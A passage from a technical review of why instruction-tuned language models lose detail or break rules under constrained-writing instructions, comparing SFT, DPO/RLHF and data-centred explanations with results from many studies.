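Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) address constrained writing more directly in *One Token Away from Collapse*. They argue that instruction tuning, meaning SFT often followed by preference learning, teaches a model a narrow set of templates for good answers. When a constraint rules out a common token that those templates need, the model gives a short answer with little detail.

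They wrote 40 prompts that call for explanations, advice, comparisons or technical detail, such as how vaccines work. To each they added one of eight constraints. Six were bans on commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or linking words such as "however". The other two combined the comma ban with the ban on colons or on lists. GPT-4o then compared each constrained answer with an unconstrained answer to the same question and rated both from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness. The team ran the same test on three base models and their instruction-tuned versions:

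| Model | Change in base model | Change after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11% | −17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | −26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +7% | −48% |

Four other instruction-tuned models lost between 31% and 38%. One of them, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, did worse than the 8-billion-parameter model in the table, so being larger did not prevent the drop.

The constrained answers lost content as well as words. Ten human raters who did not know which answer was constrained found similar losses, and in a subset of answers only about half of the factual claims survived the constraint. Yet the two models with reported compliance rates obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time. A checker like IFEval's would count these thin answers as successes. Even a judge that rates each answer separately can miss most of the damage. For Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini recorded an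 average drop of 3.5% when it rated the answers separately and 23.4% when it compared the two answers side by side.

The models could often write a fuller answer within the constraint. When the team let them answer freely and then rewrite the result without commas or without "the", Llama's answers kept 96% of their original length, up from 49% when it had to comply from the start. Mistral's rose from 52% to 91% and Qwen's from 13% to 59%. The team also found that a simple statistical model could predict an answer's length from the instruction-tuned model's internal state before it wrote anything, but the same method failed on base models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the constraint makes the model plan a poorer answer. But the rewriting prompt asked for a comprehensive answer and the original prompt did not, so that request may explain some of the recovery.

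Constraints that companies might use in practice had similar effects. Telling Qwen not to open with phrases such as "Certainly!" or "Great question!" cut its average answer from 448 words to 113, although the instruction didn't restrict the rest of the answer.

The averages make the comparison with base models look clearer than it is. Base models' unconstrained answers scored about 6 out of 10, against 8 or 9 for the tuned models, so their scores had less room to fall. A base model may also ignore a ban, in which case its score doesn't drop. Some bans did hurt base models. When the word "the" was banned, the Llama base model lost 23% and its tuned version 24%, while the Mistral base model lost more than its tuned version.

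The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference learning, because every tuned model it tested had already finished training. Testing the same bans after each training stage of an open recipe such as *Tülu 3* would show at which stage the damage starts.

### Which problems come from the loss itself

With enough varied examples, several of these problems would shrink. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the example answers. If 70% of writers continue with "and", 30% with "with" and none with a comma, a model with the lowest possible loss makes the same split and never writes the comma. The data would also include the other acceptable answers to a prompt, not just one. A model that matched good examples perfectly on every prompt would have no violations to correct.

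Real models never reach that ideal, and they fall furthest short on constraints that had no examples in training. They will make some errors, and the loss does not distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones. This is a limitation of the training objective, but how often it does harm depends on the data.

The training loss alone cannot explain the strongest result in Chu and colleagues' study, the near-total failure on relative directions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the failure in the card game and found that models trained with the same loss could handle new rules once the training prompts varied. Similarly, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT could raise or lower IFEval scores depending on the data.

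More examples would not make a model better at following constraints than the person or model that wrote them, because the loss treats every example as correct. GPT-4, for example, broke at least one constraint in almost a quarter of IFEval's prompts when the test was new, and a model that perfectly imitated its answers would do the same. Developers can get better results by discarding answers that fail a check, but this relies on a judgement of correctness that imitation alone does not provide.

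The standard loss uses equal weighting, but developers can change it. Yu and colleagues give a general form in which each token and each example has its own weight, and they survey methods that set the weights from the model's probabilities or uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) instead proposes giving part of the credit at each position to tokens other than the example's.

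Neither change directly identifies the tokens that decide whether an answer meets a constraint. Yu and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell hard steps from noise using probability or loss alone. A developer could give extra weight to a required closing phrase, but couldn't do the same for a ban on commas, because an answer meets that constraint by having no commas anywhere in the text.

The lack of correction is harder to fix within SFT, because a fixed set of good answers contains none of the model's own failures. Some methods in the survey add failed answers and train the model away from them. For instructions with constraints, a person or program must then decide which answers failed, so the model no longer learns from imitation alone.

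## The view that preference comparisons say too little about each constraint

Unlike SFT, preference learning gives the model bad answers to move away from. A second explanation for the failures is that this signal is too coarse, because the model gets no separate feedback on length, format, wording or tone.

### From comparisons to scores

RLHF and DPO both build on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that links comparisons to scores. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the version that developers use for reward models:

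p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

- x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it.
- r(x, y) is the score of answer y.
- p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) is the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂.
- exp is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number.

The right-hand side equals σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 1.2 and 0.7 give a 62% probability that the judge prefers the first answer, and so do scores of 101.2 and 100.7.

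To train a reward model, developers choose the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. This means minimising the following loss:

L(r) = −E [ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and E is the average over pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.47 if the chosen answer scores 0.5 higher than the rejected one, and 0.97 if it scores 0.5 lower.

RLHF then trains the language model to maximise this quantity:

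J(θ) = E [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( πθ(· | x) ‖ πref(· | x) )

- πθ is the model in training, and E now averages over the answers that it samples itself.
- πref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage, usually the model after SFT.
- KL is the KL divergence between the two models.
- β sets the price of drifting away from the reference. With a small β, the model can change a great deal to gain a higher score.

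DPO reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. For a given r, the model that maximises J gives each answer a probability proportional to πref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log [πθ(y | x)/πref(y | x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it drops out of the difference. Putting the result into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss, which *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) writes in this form:

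L(θ) = −E [ log σ( β [ log πθ(y⁺ | x)/πref(y⁺ | x) − log πθ(y⁻ | x)/πref(y⁻ | x) ] ) ]

Each of the two inner terms is a log-ratio, which is positive if the answer has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely. The margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, and it replaces the difference in scores.

### How the loss can fall while the good answer becomes less likely

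Because the loss depends only on the margin, very different changes can look equally good. With β = 0.1:

| | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Case A | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Case B | −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

In case A, the chosen answer has become about seven times as likely as before. In case B, it has become about 148 times less likely, but the rejected answer's probability has fallen by an even larger factor, so the loss is the same as in case A. The factor of 148 is less drastic than it sounds, because over a 100-token answer it amounts to a drop of about 5% in the probability of each token.

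*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on test prompts too, where the likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers drops sharply. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes. A modified loss reduced that share to 4.21%.

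*Unintentional Unalignment* acknowledges that displacement is not always harmful. If probability moves from one comma-free leaflet to other comma-free leaflets, the user is no worse off. But the training loss doesn't control where the probability goes. In tests with one-token answers, when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the chosen one.

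*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that displacement is riskier when only a few answers are correct, and cites losses in mathematics and reasoning. Prompts with several hard constraints also have few correct answers, since most possible answers break at least one constraint. However, none of these studies measured how displacement affects constraint following.

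One remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer, which pulls its probability back up. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used this added loss, and its chosen answers kept roughly their original likelihood. The study included no run without the added loss, so it can't show that the loss was responsible.

### One verdict for five constraints

Suppose a judge compares two leaflets for the Lisbon prompt. One meets all five constraints. The other begins "Lisbon welcomes you with steep lanes, bright tiles and the smell of grilled sardines" and breaks only the ban on commas. The judge prefers the first, but the preference pair doesn't include the reason. It could be the comma, the sardines, the extra length or the chatty opening. Even if it were clear that a constraint had decided the matter, it could be any of the five. A comparison has two possible outcomes, while separate verdicts on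 five constraints have 32 for a single answer.

In DPO, this vagueness reaches every token. One update changes the parameters in the direction

β σ(−m) · [ ∇ log πθ(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log πθ(y⁻ | x) ]

where m is the margin. The factor in front is the same for the whole pair, so the update pushes down "sardines" with the same weight as the forbidden comma. The exception is a shared beginning. If both answers open with the same words, those words have the same probability in each and cancel out. After the first difference, even identical words follow different text and no longer cancel.

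A reward model has a different problem, because it combines the quality of the work, the style and every constraint into a single score. If lively writing adds 0.8 to the score and the comma subtracts 0.5, a lively leaflet with the comma scores 0.3 higher than a plainer one without it, and RLHF makes answers like the first more likely. The user meant the ban as a requirement, but good writing can outweigh a violation in the score.

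A large number of pairs can make up for much of the information missing from each comparison. When prompts ban commas, commas will appear more often in the rejected answers, while an unrelated detail, such as a mention of sardines, should appear about equally often in chosen and rejected answers. Coarse preference labels would then slow learning but not prevent it, as long as the judge notices the commas.

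### How well reward models detect violations

Many reward models do not reliably score answers that meet a constraint above answers that break it. For one part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues added a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" to 160 prompts. Each prompt came with one answer that met the constraint and three that broke it, and the reward model had to give the compliant answer the highest score. They also checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not made the compliant answer worse in other ways. Random guessing would score 25%. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 66.3%, and the median among the 21 leading models was 45%. The same Skywork model scored 98.4% at distinguishing on-topic answers from off-topic ones.

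These were all hard constraints. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) also covered soft constraints in *IF-RewardBench*, which has 842 instructions with about five constraints each. For each instruction, they took several answers from a single model, which keeps the writing similar in style and quality. Human annotators then recorded which constraints each answer met. One answer ranked above another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more.

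The team measured how closely each judge's ranking matched this one by Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones:

| Judge | Judging whole answers | Checking each constraint on a list |
|---|---|---|
| Best dedicated reward model | 0.13 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.51 | 0.57 |
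| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 0.61 |
| Humans | – | 0.76 |

The Skywork model was again the best reward model here, but its scores were only weakly related to how many constraints the answers met when the answers were similar in other respects. Reward-model training may not be the main cause, because Llama 3.3 70B, a general model, did even worse when it judged whole answers. Every general model in the table did better with a list of constraints, and the weaker ones improved most.

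A reward model also can't show which rule an answer broke. *CompliBench* (2026) notes this limitation in its tests on service conversations with company guidelines. In those tests, one leading reward model detected fewer than half of the violations, and none judged more than 38% of whole conversations correctly.

Even with a list, judges in IF-RewardBench were better at confirming that an answer met a constraint than at spotting a violation. *SEQUOR* (2026) found the opposite with judges that checked one constraint at a time. Its violating answers came from models told to break the constraint, so the violations were probably more obvious than accidental ones.

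### Same method, different judges

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested whether poor verdicts lead to worse training by changing the judge while keeping the rest of the method nearly the same. The researchers sampled two answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of a large set of real user requests. They had different judges pick the better answer, then trained the model on each judge's choices with DPO.

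For the checklist version, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements for each request and scored both answers on every item. A program also checked the items that code could test. The answer with the higher weighted average became the chosen one. The table gives all-constraints rates on IFEval and on FollowBench, a test that includes soft constraints, along with win rates on the chat test AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

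| Judge | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | FollowBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5% | 75.0% | 71.4% | 36.2% |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0% | 75.8% | 69.5% | 41.5% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2% | 73.8% | 70.4% | 38.1% |
| 72B model, no checklist | 68.9% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 33.4% |
| 72B model with checklist and code | 72.6% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 37.1% |

The Skywork model used here is older than the leader on RewardBench 2. With it as judge, chat quality rose by five points, but strict performance on IFEval fell by more than four. This is what one would expect if good writing can outweigh a broken constraint in a single score.

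The most informative comparison is between the two versions that used the same 72B model. The checklist raised the FollowBench result by five points, or by 3.5 points without the code. DPO received only one verdict per pair in both versions, so much of the problem lay in comparisons that were wrong or poorly chosen. The selection of pairs may also have contributed to the gain, because the checklist version kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item.

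The gains were uneven, however. Under strict scoring, the checklist only held the IFEval score steady, and the researchers warn that small differences on that test are probably noise. Checklists can also omit things a good answer needs. In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the team added a general requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and in a suitable style.

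Reward models did better in a later experiment. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge that gives an explanation and a verdict for each constraint. They compared it with the newer Skywork reward model on pairs in which only one answer met every constraint. The Skywork model picked the compliant answer in 57% to 71% of cases, depending on the test set, and IF-CRITIC in 88% to 98%. The comparison favours IF-CRITIC because the team left out pairs that IF-CRITIC had scored as ties.

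The Skywork reward model and IF-CRITIC were then each used to build DPO pairs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the first turn of Multi-IF, a multilingual test of hard constraints, the model's score rose from 76.1% to 77.9% with Skywork and to 81.3% with IF-CRITIC. On CFBench, which covers more kinds of constraint, the two judges produced about the same result. A reward model with mediocre accuracy can therefore still be useful, at least when it picks the best and worst of ten sampled answers, as it did here.

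### The shortage of good answers

For hard constraints, a program can replace the judge, but pairs still require an answer good enough to be the chosen one. Pyatkin and colleagues ran into this problem when they built DPO data from prompts with up to five constraints. They sampled answers from five models and let programs check them:

| Model | Prompts on which it met every constraint |
|---|---|
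| Qwen 72B | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 15% |
| Yi 34B | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% |

Using several models had limited benefit because they mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts. Of the prompts that models got completely right, 54% had only one constraint and 2% had five. The team still collected 31,751 prompts with usable pairs, but such data contain few examples of the combinations that are hardest for models. RLVR needs no finished pairs, which is one reason Pyatkin and colleagues favour it.

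Their requirement that the chosen answer meet every constraint may have been stricter than necessary. In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models on prompts with four constraints. Pairs in which the chosen answer met three constraints and the rejected answer met none worked about as well as pairs in which the chosen answer met all four and the rejected answer met one. The resulting models scored 79.0% and 79.2% on IFEval. The gap between the two answers mattered more than whether the chosen answer met every constraint, so an answer that misses a constraint can still be used as the chosen one.

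### Pairs built around constraints

The study by Kim and colleagues is also the best evidence that preference pairs can teach more than the constraints they contain. The researchers wrote 23 hard constraints that do not occur in IFEval and combined four to six of them in each of 48,000 prompts. A program counted how many constraints each sampled answer met. After DPO on some of these data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct met every constraint on about 79% of IFEval prompts, up from 71.7%. SFT on the chosen answers alone reached about 75%, so the rejected answers contributed to the improvement.

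Some of the new constraints resemble IFEval's. For example, one bans full stops, and an IFEval constraint bans commas. The gain therefore shows transfer to new but fairly similar templates. On test prompts with six constraints, the share of responses that met all six rose from 7% to about 14%, which is still low.

The experiments also tested which pairs help most. Pairs whose answers differed on just one constraint helped least, even though they isolate that constraint. When the chosen answer met all four constraints, the IFEval score after training was 79.2% if the rejected answer met one of them, 77.4% if it met two and 74.1% if it met three.

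The likely reason is that the two answers, sampled separately, also differed in many irrelevant ways. Kim and colleagues built a second set of pairs with a tree search, which explores several continuations of the same partial answer. The answers in each pair share a beginning, which cancels out of the DPO loss. In their comparisons on prompts with four or five constraints, the shared beginning raised the IFEval score by an average of 1.5 points for pairs one constraint apart and 0.3 points for pairs two apart, and lowered it slightly on average for pairs three apart. Removing irrelevant differences helped most where the preference depended on a single constraint, as the coarse-signal explanation predicts. The effect is small, though, and Kim and colleagues judge that it doesn't justify the extra complexity of tree search in ordinary use.

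Wen and colleagues isolated the difference more cleanly when they trained IF-CRITIC itself. Its output has a separate segment for each constraint, so they could take a flawed evaluation, replace only the segments with wrong verdicts and use the corrected version as the chosen answer. Averaged over four test sets, the judge's F1 score rose from 0.82 before preference learning to 0.87 after training on these pairs, but fell to 0.81 after training on ordinary pairs of separately sampled evaluations. This is strong evidence that irrelevant differences can spoil the training signal. However, the method suits a list of verdicts better than a leaflet, because a text can't be cut from five sentences to three by replacing one segment and leaving the rest alone.

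According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, several studies attribute likelihood displacement to pairs of similar answers. Making the answers more alike to isolate a constraint may therefore lower the probability of both during training.

Other methods control how the chosen and rejected answers differ by changing the instruction. *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model split an instruction into its constraints, drop some at random and answer both versions. It uses the answer to the full instruction as the chosen one and the other answer as the rejected one. *Tülu 3* uses the same idea but has GPT-4o relax the constraint. *MuSC* also gives each token its own weight in the DPO loss, based on how the model's uncertainty at that token differs between the two instructions. This directly addresses the equal weighting of tokens, although uncertainty is only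 an indirect sign of a violation.

MuSC raised the share of FollowBench instructions on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct met every constraint from 62.4% to 66.7%, and raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score by almost three points. When GPT-4 instead picked the better of the model's own answers as a whole, the FollowBench share stayed about the same, at 62.2%. A stronger judge evidently did not help much when the answers were too similar in how well they followed the instruction.

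Another option is to grade the pairs by difficulty, as Ren, Zeng and colleagues do in *Step-by-Step Mastery* (2025). GPT-4o added constraints to each instruction one at a time, up to five, and wrote a new answer at every step. It then compared the new answer with the best one so far, since an answer to a longer instruction may miss an earlier constraint. The model trained first on instructions with one to three constraints, then on those with four or five. The team added an SFT term to the DPO loss for stability. They compare their set of about 17,000 pairs, which includes soft constraints, with an earlier one from Qianyu He and colleagues' *From Complex to Simple* (2024), which has almost 13,000 pairs and covers only hard constraints.

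The full method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's FollowBench score from 51.7% to 54.6% and its average across IFEval's four scores from 74.3% to 78.5%. DPO on the same pairs without the easy-to-hard order reached 53.1% and 78.4%, so the order made a modest difference on FollowBench and almost none on IFEval. SFT on the preferred answers reached 52.3% and 75.4%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, however, SFT on the preferred answers raised the IFEval average from 55.0% to 64.1%, compared with 60.4% for the full DPO method.

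## The view that the training data, not the method, sets the limit

A third explanation of the failures is that SFT can teach general skills but fails when the training data have too little variety, too few answers or poor ones. The Mistral result, in which SFT on good answers beat the full DPO method, fits this explanation. The best evidence for it comes from three studies that changed the data but kept the same SFT loss. All three trained models on puzzles or mathematics, so their results may not hold for constrained writing.

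### Instructions that never change

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (October 2025), Lin and colleagues investigated why SFT failed when Chu and colleagues changed the rules of the card game. They suspected the cause was the training prompts, which all said that face cards count as 10. A model could therefore ignore that sentence and still predict every example answer.

They tested this idea with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts that always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompts called the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, both models scored 0%. When the team used the same test prompts but scored the answers by the old names, Qwen succeeded 93% of the time and Llama 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they kept using the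 old names instead of the ones in the prompt.

The obvious remedy was to vary the prompts. In each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues replaced the four names with random words and explained them in the prompt. In the card game, they used several different values for face cards, such as 8 or 9. They also tried example answers with written-out reasoning, which work through the problem before giving the solution. These are the success rates for Qwen:

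| Training | Sokoban, moves called 1 to 4 | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, faces count as 5 | Cards, faces count as 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers alone | 0% | 19% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 89% | 9% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT, written-out reasoning | 80% | 28% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT, both | 98% | 40% | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 69% | 10% | 80% | 80% |

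Varied prompts solved the problem of new names and helped with face cards worth 5. They had almost no effect in the last column, which shows results for the rule change that Chu and colleagues used. That test also requires arithmetic with card values above 10, which never came up in training, and written-out reasoning was what improved performance there.

SFT with both changes beat reinforcement learning on every test except five-card hands with Llama. But the comparison overstates SFT's advantage. Reinforcement learning worked badly for Llama on Sokoban, reaching only 43% even on the version used in training. More importantly, SFT was passing on skills that reinforcement learning had already produced. The written-out reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which the team had first trained on each puzzle with reinforcement learning. They then sampled 16 answers per prompt from that model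 and kept only the correct ones.

Constraint data can contain the same shortcut. If every training prompt includes "use at most 30 sentences" and every example answer is short, a model can learn to write short answers without using the number in the prompt.

### Longer training and better answers

The second study, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), comes closest to constrained writing because its tests include IFEval. Ren and colleagues trained base models on 20,480 maths problems with solutions and full reasoning from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. None of this data targeted constraints.

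After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B did worse on IFEval than before training. After eight passes, the share of constraints it met under strict scoring had risen from 64.2% to 68.9%. Ren and colleagues found a similar dip and recovery on several other tests, and suspect that some reports of poor generalisation come from runs that stopped too early.

At a fixed number of updates, repeating examples led to a higher score than adding new ones. Eight passes through about 2,500 problems gave an IFEval score of 63.4%, and one pass through all 20,480 gave 59.8%, both below the starting point. The successful run used batches eight times as large, so it had both variety and repetition.

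The team then kept the training schedule fixed and changed the answers. The table gives per-constraint rates on IFEval under strict scoring:

| Training data | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.2% | 54.8% | 51.1% |
| Maths, Qwen3-32B's solutions with full reasoning | 68.9% | 56.6% | 46.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 71.7% | 63.7% | 52.6% |
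| The same problems, human-written solutions | 52.8% | 37.8% | 39.1% |
| An arithmetic puzzle, with full reasoning | 61.3% | 52.3% | 39.6% |

The third and fourth rows use the same problems and the same loss, but their scores differ by 13 to 26 points. The human-written solutions were often short and skipped steps. Quality may not be the only cause, because Qwen3-32B was already trained as an assistant, and a base model that copies its tidy answers may also learn an assistant's general habits along with the mathematics. Either way, SFT on one set of answers damaged constraint following and SFT on another improved it, which is hard to explain by the loss alone.

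Good data were not enough for a weak model. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same maths data with full reasoning gained little or got worse on every test, and it mostly imitated the length of the solutions.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same problems, with the same batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on five reasoning tests, and the results for other abilities were mixed. They do not claim a general advantage for SFT, since the two runs used different amounts of computation. SFT also used a stronger model's solutions, while GRPO used only the model's own attempts.

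### Giving both methods the same number of answers

Even when SFT and reinforcement learning use the same prompts, their training data differ greatly, because reinforcement learning usually samples several answers to each prompt and SFT often uses a single example. If reinforcement learning then generalises better, the cause could be the method or the extra answers.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, separated the two. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems, sampling eight answers to each. They then built SFT datasets that matched this run in four different ways:

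| What SFT and GRPO have in common | SFT examples |
|---|---|
| The problems | About 15,000, with one correct answer each |
| The problems GRPO solved at least once | About 10,000, with one correct answer each |
| The number of correct answers per problem | 39,623 |
| The number of sampled answers per problem | 138,264, of which 98,641 are wrong |

The measure of generalisation was the average score on twelve reasoning tests outside mathematics, on subjects from medicine to flight booking. When SFT and GRPO were matched only on their training problems, SFT did about as well as GRPO on mathematics but worse on these other tests. It came close to GRPO when both had the same number of correct answers, and caught up when both had the same number of sampled answers.

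Whether it caught up depended on which model had written the answers. The base model averaged 33.8 on the twelve tests and the GRPO model 43.8. SFT scored as follows:

| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | As many answers as GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The model trained with GRPO | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% GRPO model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

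SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B stayed seven points behind GRPO even when the amounts of data matched. SFT matched GRPO only when it used answers from the model that GRPO had already trained, and getting those answers requires running reinforcement learning first. The pattern was similar for a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, but the gap was smaller. GRPO scored 42.5, SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 39.7, and SFT on an equal mixture scored 42.6.

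Yu and colleagues describe methods that may avoid this dependence. These methods keep the model's own correct answers and have it rewrite reference solutions in its own words, which also produces examples close to what the model would naturally write.

Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than reinforcement learning, but SFT's lead of 0.6 points is too small to support that. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4, and they did not repeat the training to see how much results vary between runs. Their data do support the weaker claim that SFT can match GRPO.

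When SFT used one answer per problem from the GRPO model, almost three quarters of its deficit in the twelve-test average came from two closely related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should score around 10%, yet the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%. This suggests that the model often gave answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read, so some of what looks like weak reasoning may be a failure to follow the required format.

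### Why more answers might help

In the largest dataset, 71% of the answers were wrong, and the model was trained on all of them as if they were correct. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 wrong answers with correct ones, the average score barely changed, from 43.7 to 43.4. They suggest that wrong solutions still contain many valid steps.

Extra passes through fewer answers worked less well than training on the full dataset, even with the same total computation. This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Ren and colleagues that repetition helps, because the full dataset also repeated each problem eight times, with a different solution each time.

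The variety exposed the model to rarer ways of solving a problem. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the solution methods and found 138, such as factoring or arguments from symmetry. The answers sampled during GRPO covered 137 of these. An SFT dataset from the GRPO model covered 101 with one answer per problem and 132 with eight. When the researchers removed solutions that used rare methods, the trained model used those methods less on MMLU-Pro, and the number of correct answers that used them fell from 108 to 40.

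They also prove a version of this for a very simple one-layer model, in which each question has K valid methods and each test question requires one particular method. Reinforcement learning teaches the model all K methods about equally, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K³. SFT does as well if the required method appears in at least 1/log K of the examples for that question. If it appears in at most 1/K of them, the SFT model is right no more than half the time. The proof favors reinforcement learning, though, because training there uses the exact probability of all correct answers. A real model has to sample a rare method before it can be rewarded for it.

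Writers can meet a constraint in different ways, just as people can solve a problem by different methods. For example, a writer can avoid commas by splitting a sentence, joining two items with "and" or dropping an aside. One example answer might use only one of these techniques, while eight answers would probably include several.

### Building constraints from finished answers

For constraints, the data explanation calls for large datasets with many kinds of requirement and good answers. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RECAST*, built one by starting from answers and working back to instructions:

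1. They took about 30,000 instructions and answers from the constraint data that Lambert and colleagues had made for *Tülu 3*.
2. Nine programs examined each answer for features such as length, keywords or a particular layout, and used what they found to fill in constraint templates. From the Lisbon leaflet, for example, they could derive "use the word 'river' twice".
3. A language model decided which of ten kinds of soft constraint suited the answer, such as style or background information, and wrote specific ones. A filter removed any that the answer did not meet.
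4. A language model chose constraints from this pool that suited the original instruction. Several models then worked them into a new instruction, and a vote among models picked the best version.
5. Several models answered the new instruction, and another vote picked the best answer for its accuracy, conciseness and adherence to the constraints.

The resulting dataset has 29,939 examples, with an average of 13.4 constraints each (4.8 hard and 8.6 soft), and cost about $175 to build. Constraints chosen at random often contradict one another, but those in each pool are unlikely to, because a single real answer met them all.

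The last step is the weak point because the new answer selected by vote may break some of the constraints. When Guo and colleagues tested existing models on similar prompts with only five constraints, the best one met all five 25% of the time. The training prompts have more than twice as many constraints on average, so many of the training answers probably contain violations, which SFT teaches the model to copy.

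Guo and colleagues trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on RECAST and on several other datasets, using the same SFT settings. The most useful comparison is with the original *Tülu 3* examples, since the two datasets are about the same size and have the same source. The table gives all-constraints rates on their own test, which has four levels of difficulty, and on two outside tests. IFEval uses loose scoring here:

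| Training | 5 constraints | 10 | 15 | All available | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations | 10.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 46.4% | 45.4% |
| SFT on the *Tülu 3* examples | 19.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 73.9% | 55.4% |
| SFT on RECAST | 18.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 76.3% | 57.1% |
| SFT on RECAST, then reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 6.5% | 77.4% | 61.8% |

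RECAST helped with ten or more constraints, but the model still failed on more than 90% of prompts. The differences are also small. Nearly all the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 prompts per level, so the gain at ten constraints would be eight more prompts.

The extra examples mostly improved performance on soft constraints and apparently did little to make the model precise. At the hardest level, the model met every soft constraint on 52% of prompts, up from 42%, and every hard constraint on 8%, up from 4%.

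The results are weak evidence of generalisation to unseen constraints. Guo and colleagues drew their own test from the RECAST data, so its constraints come from the same templates as the training data. On IFEval, training on the *Tülu 3* examples already gave most of the advantage over ShareGPT, and Lambert and colleagues had written those examples around IFEval's constraint types. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, RECAST lowered the IFEval score slightly, from 73.9% to 73.4%. The gain on FollowBench, from 56.9% to 59.6%, is better evidence of transfer because that test is less closely tied to the training data.

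### Whether the maths results carry over

None of these four studies compared the two methods on constrained writing with matched data. In *RECAST*, reinforcement learning continued training the SFT model, so its gains could come from the method or from the extra training. Kim and colleagues compared SFT and DPO using the same chosen answers, but DPO also used the rejected ones.

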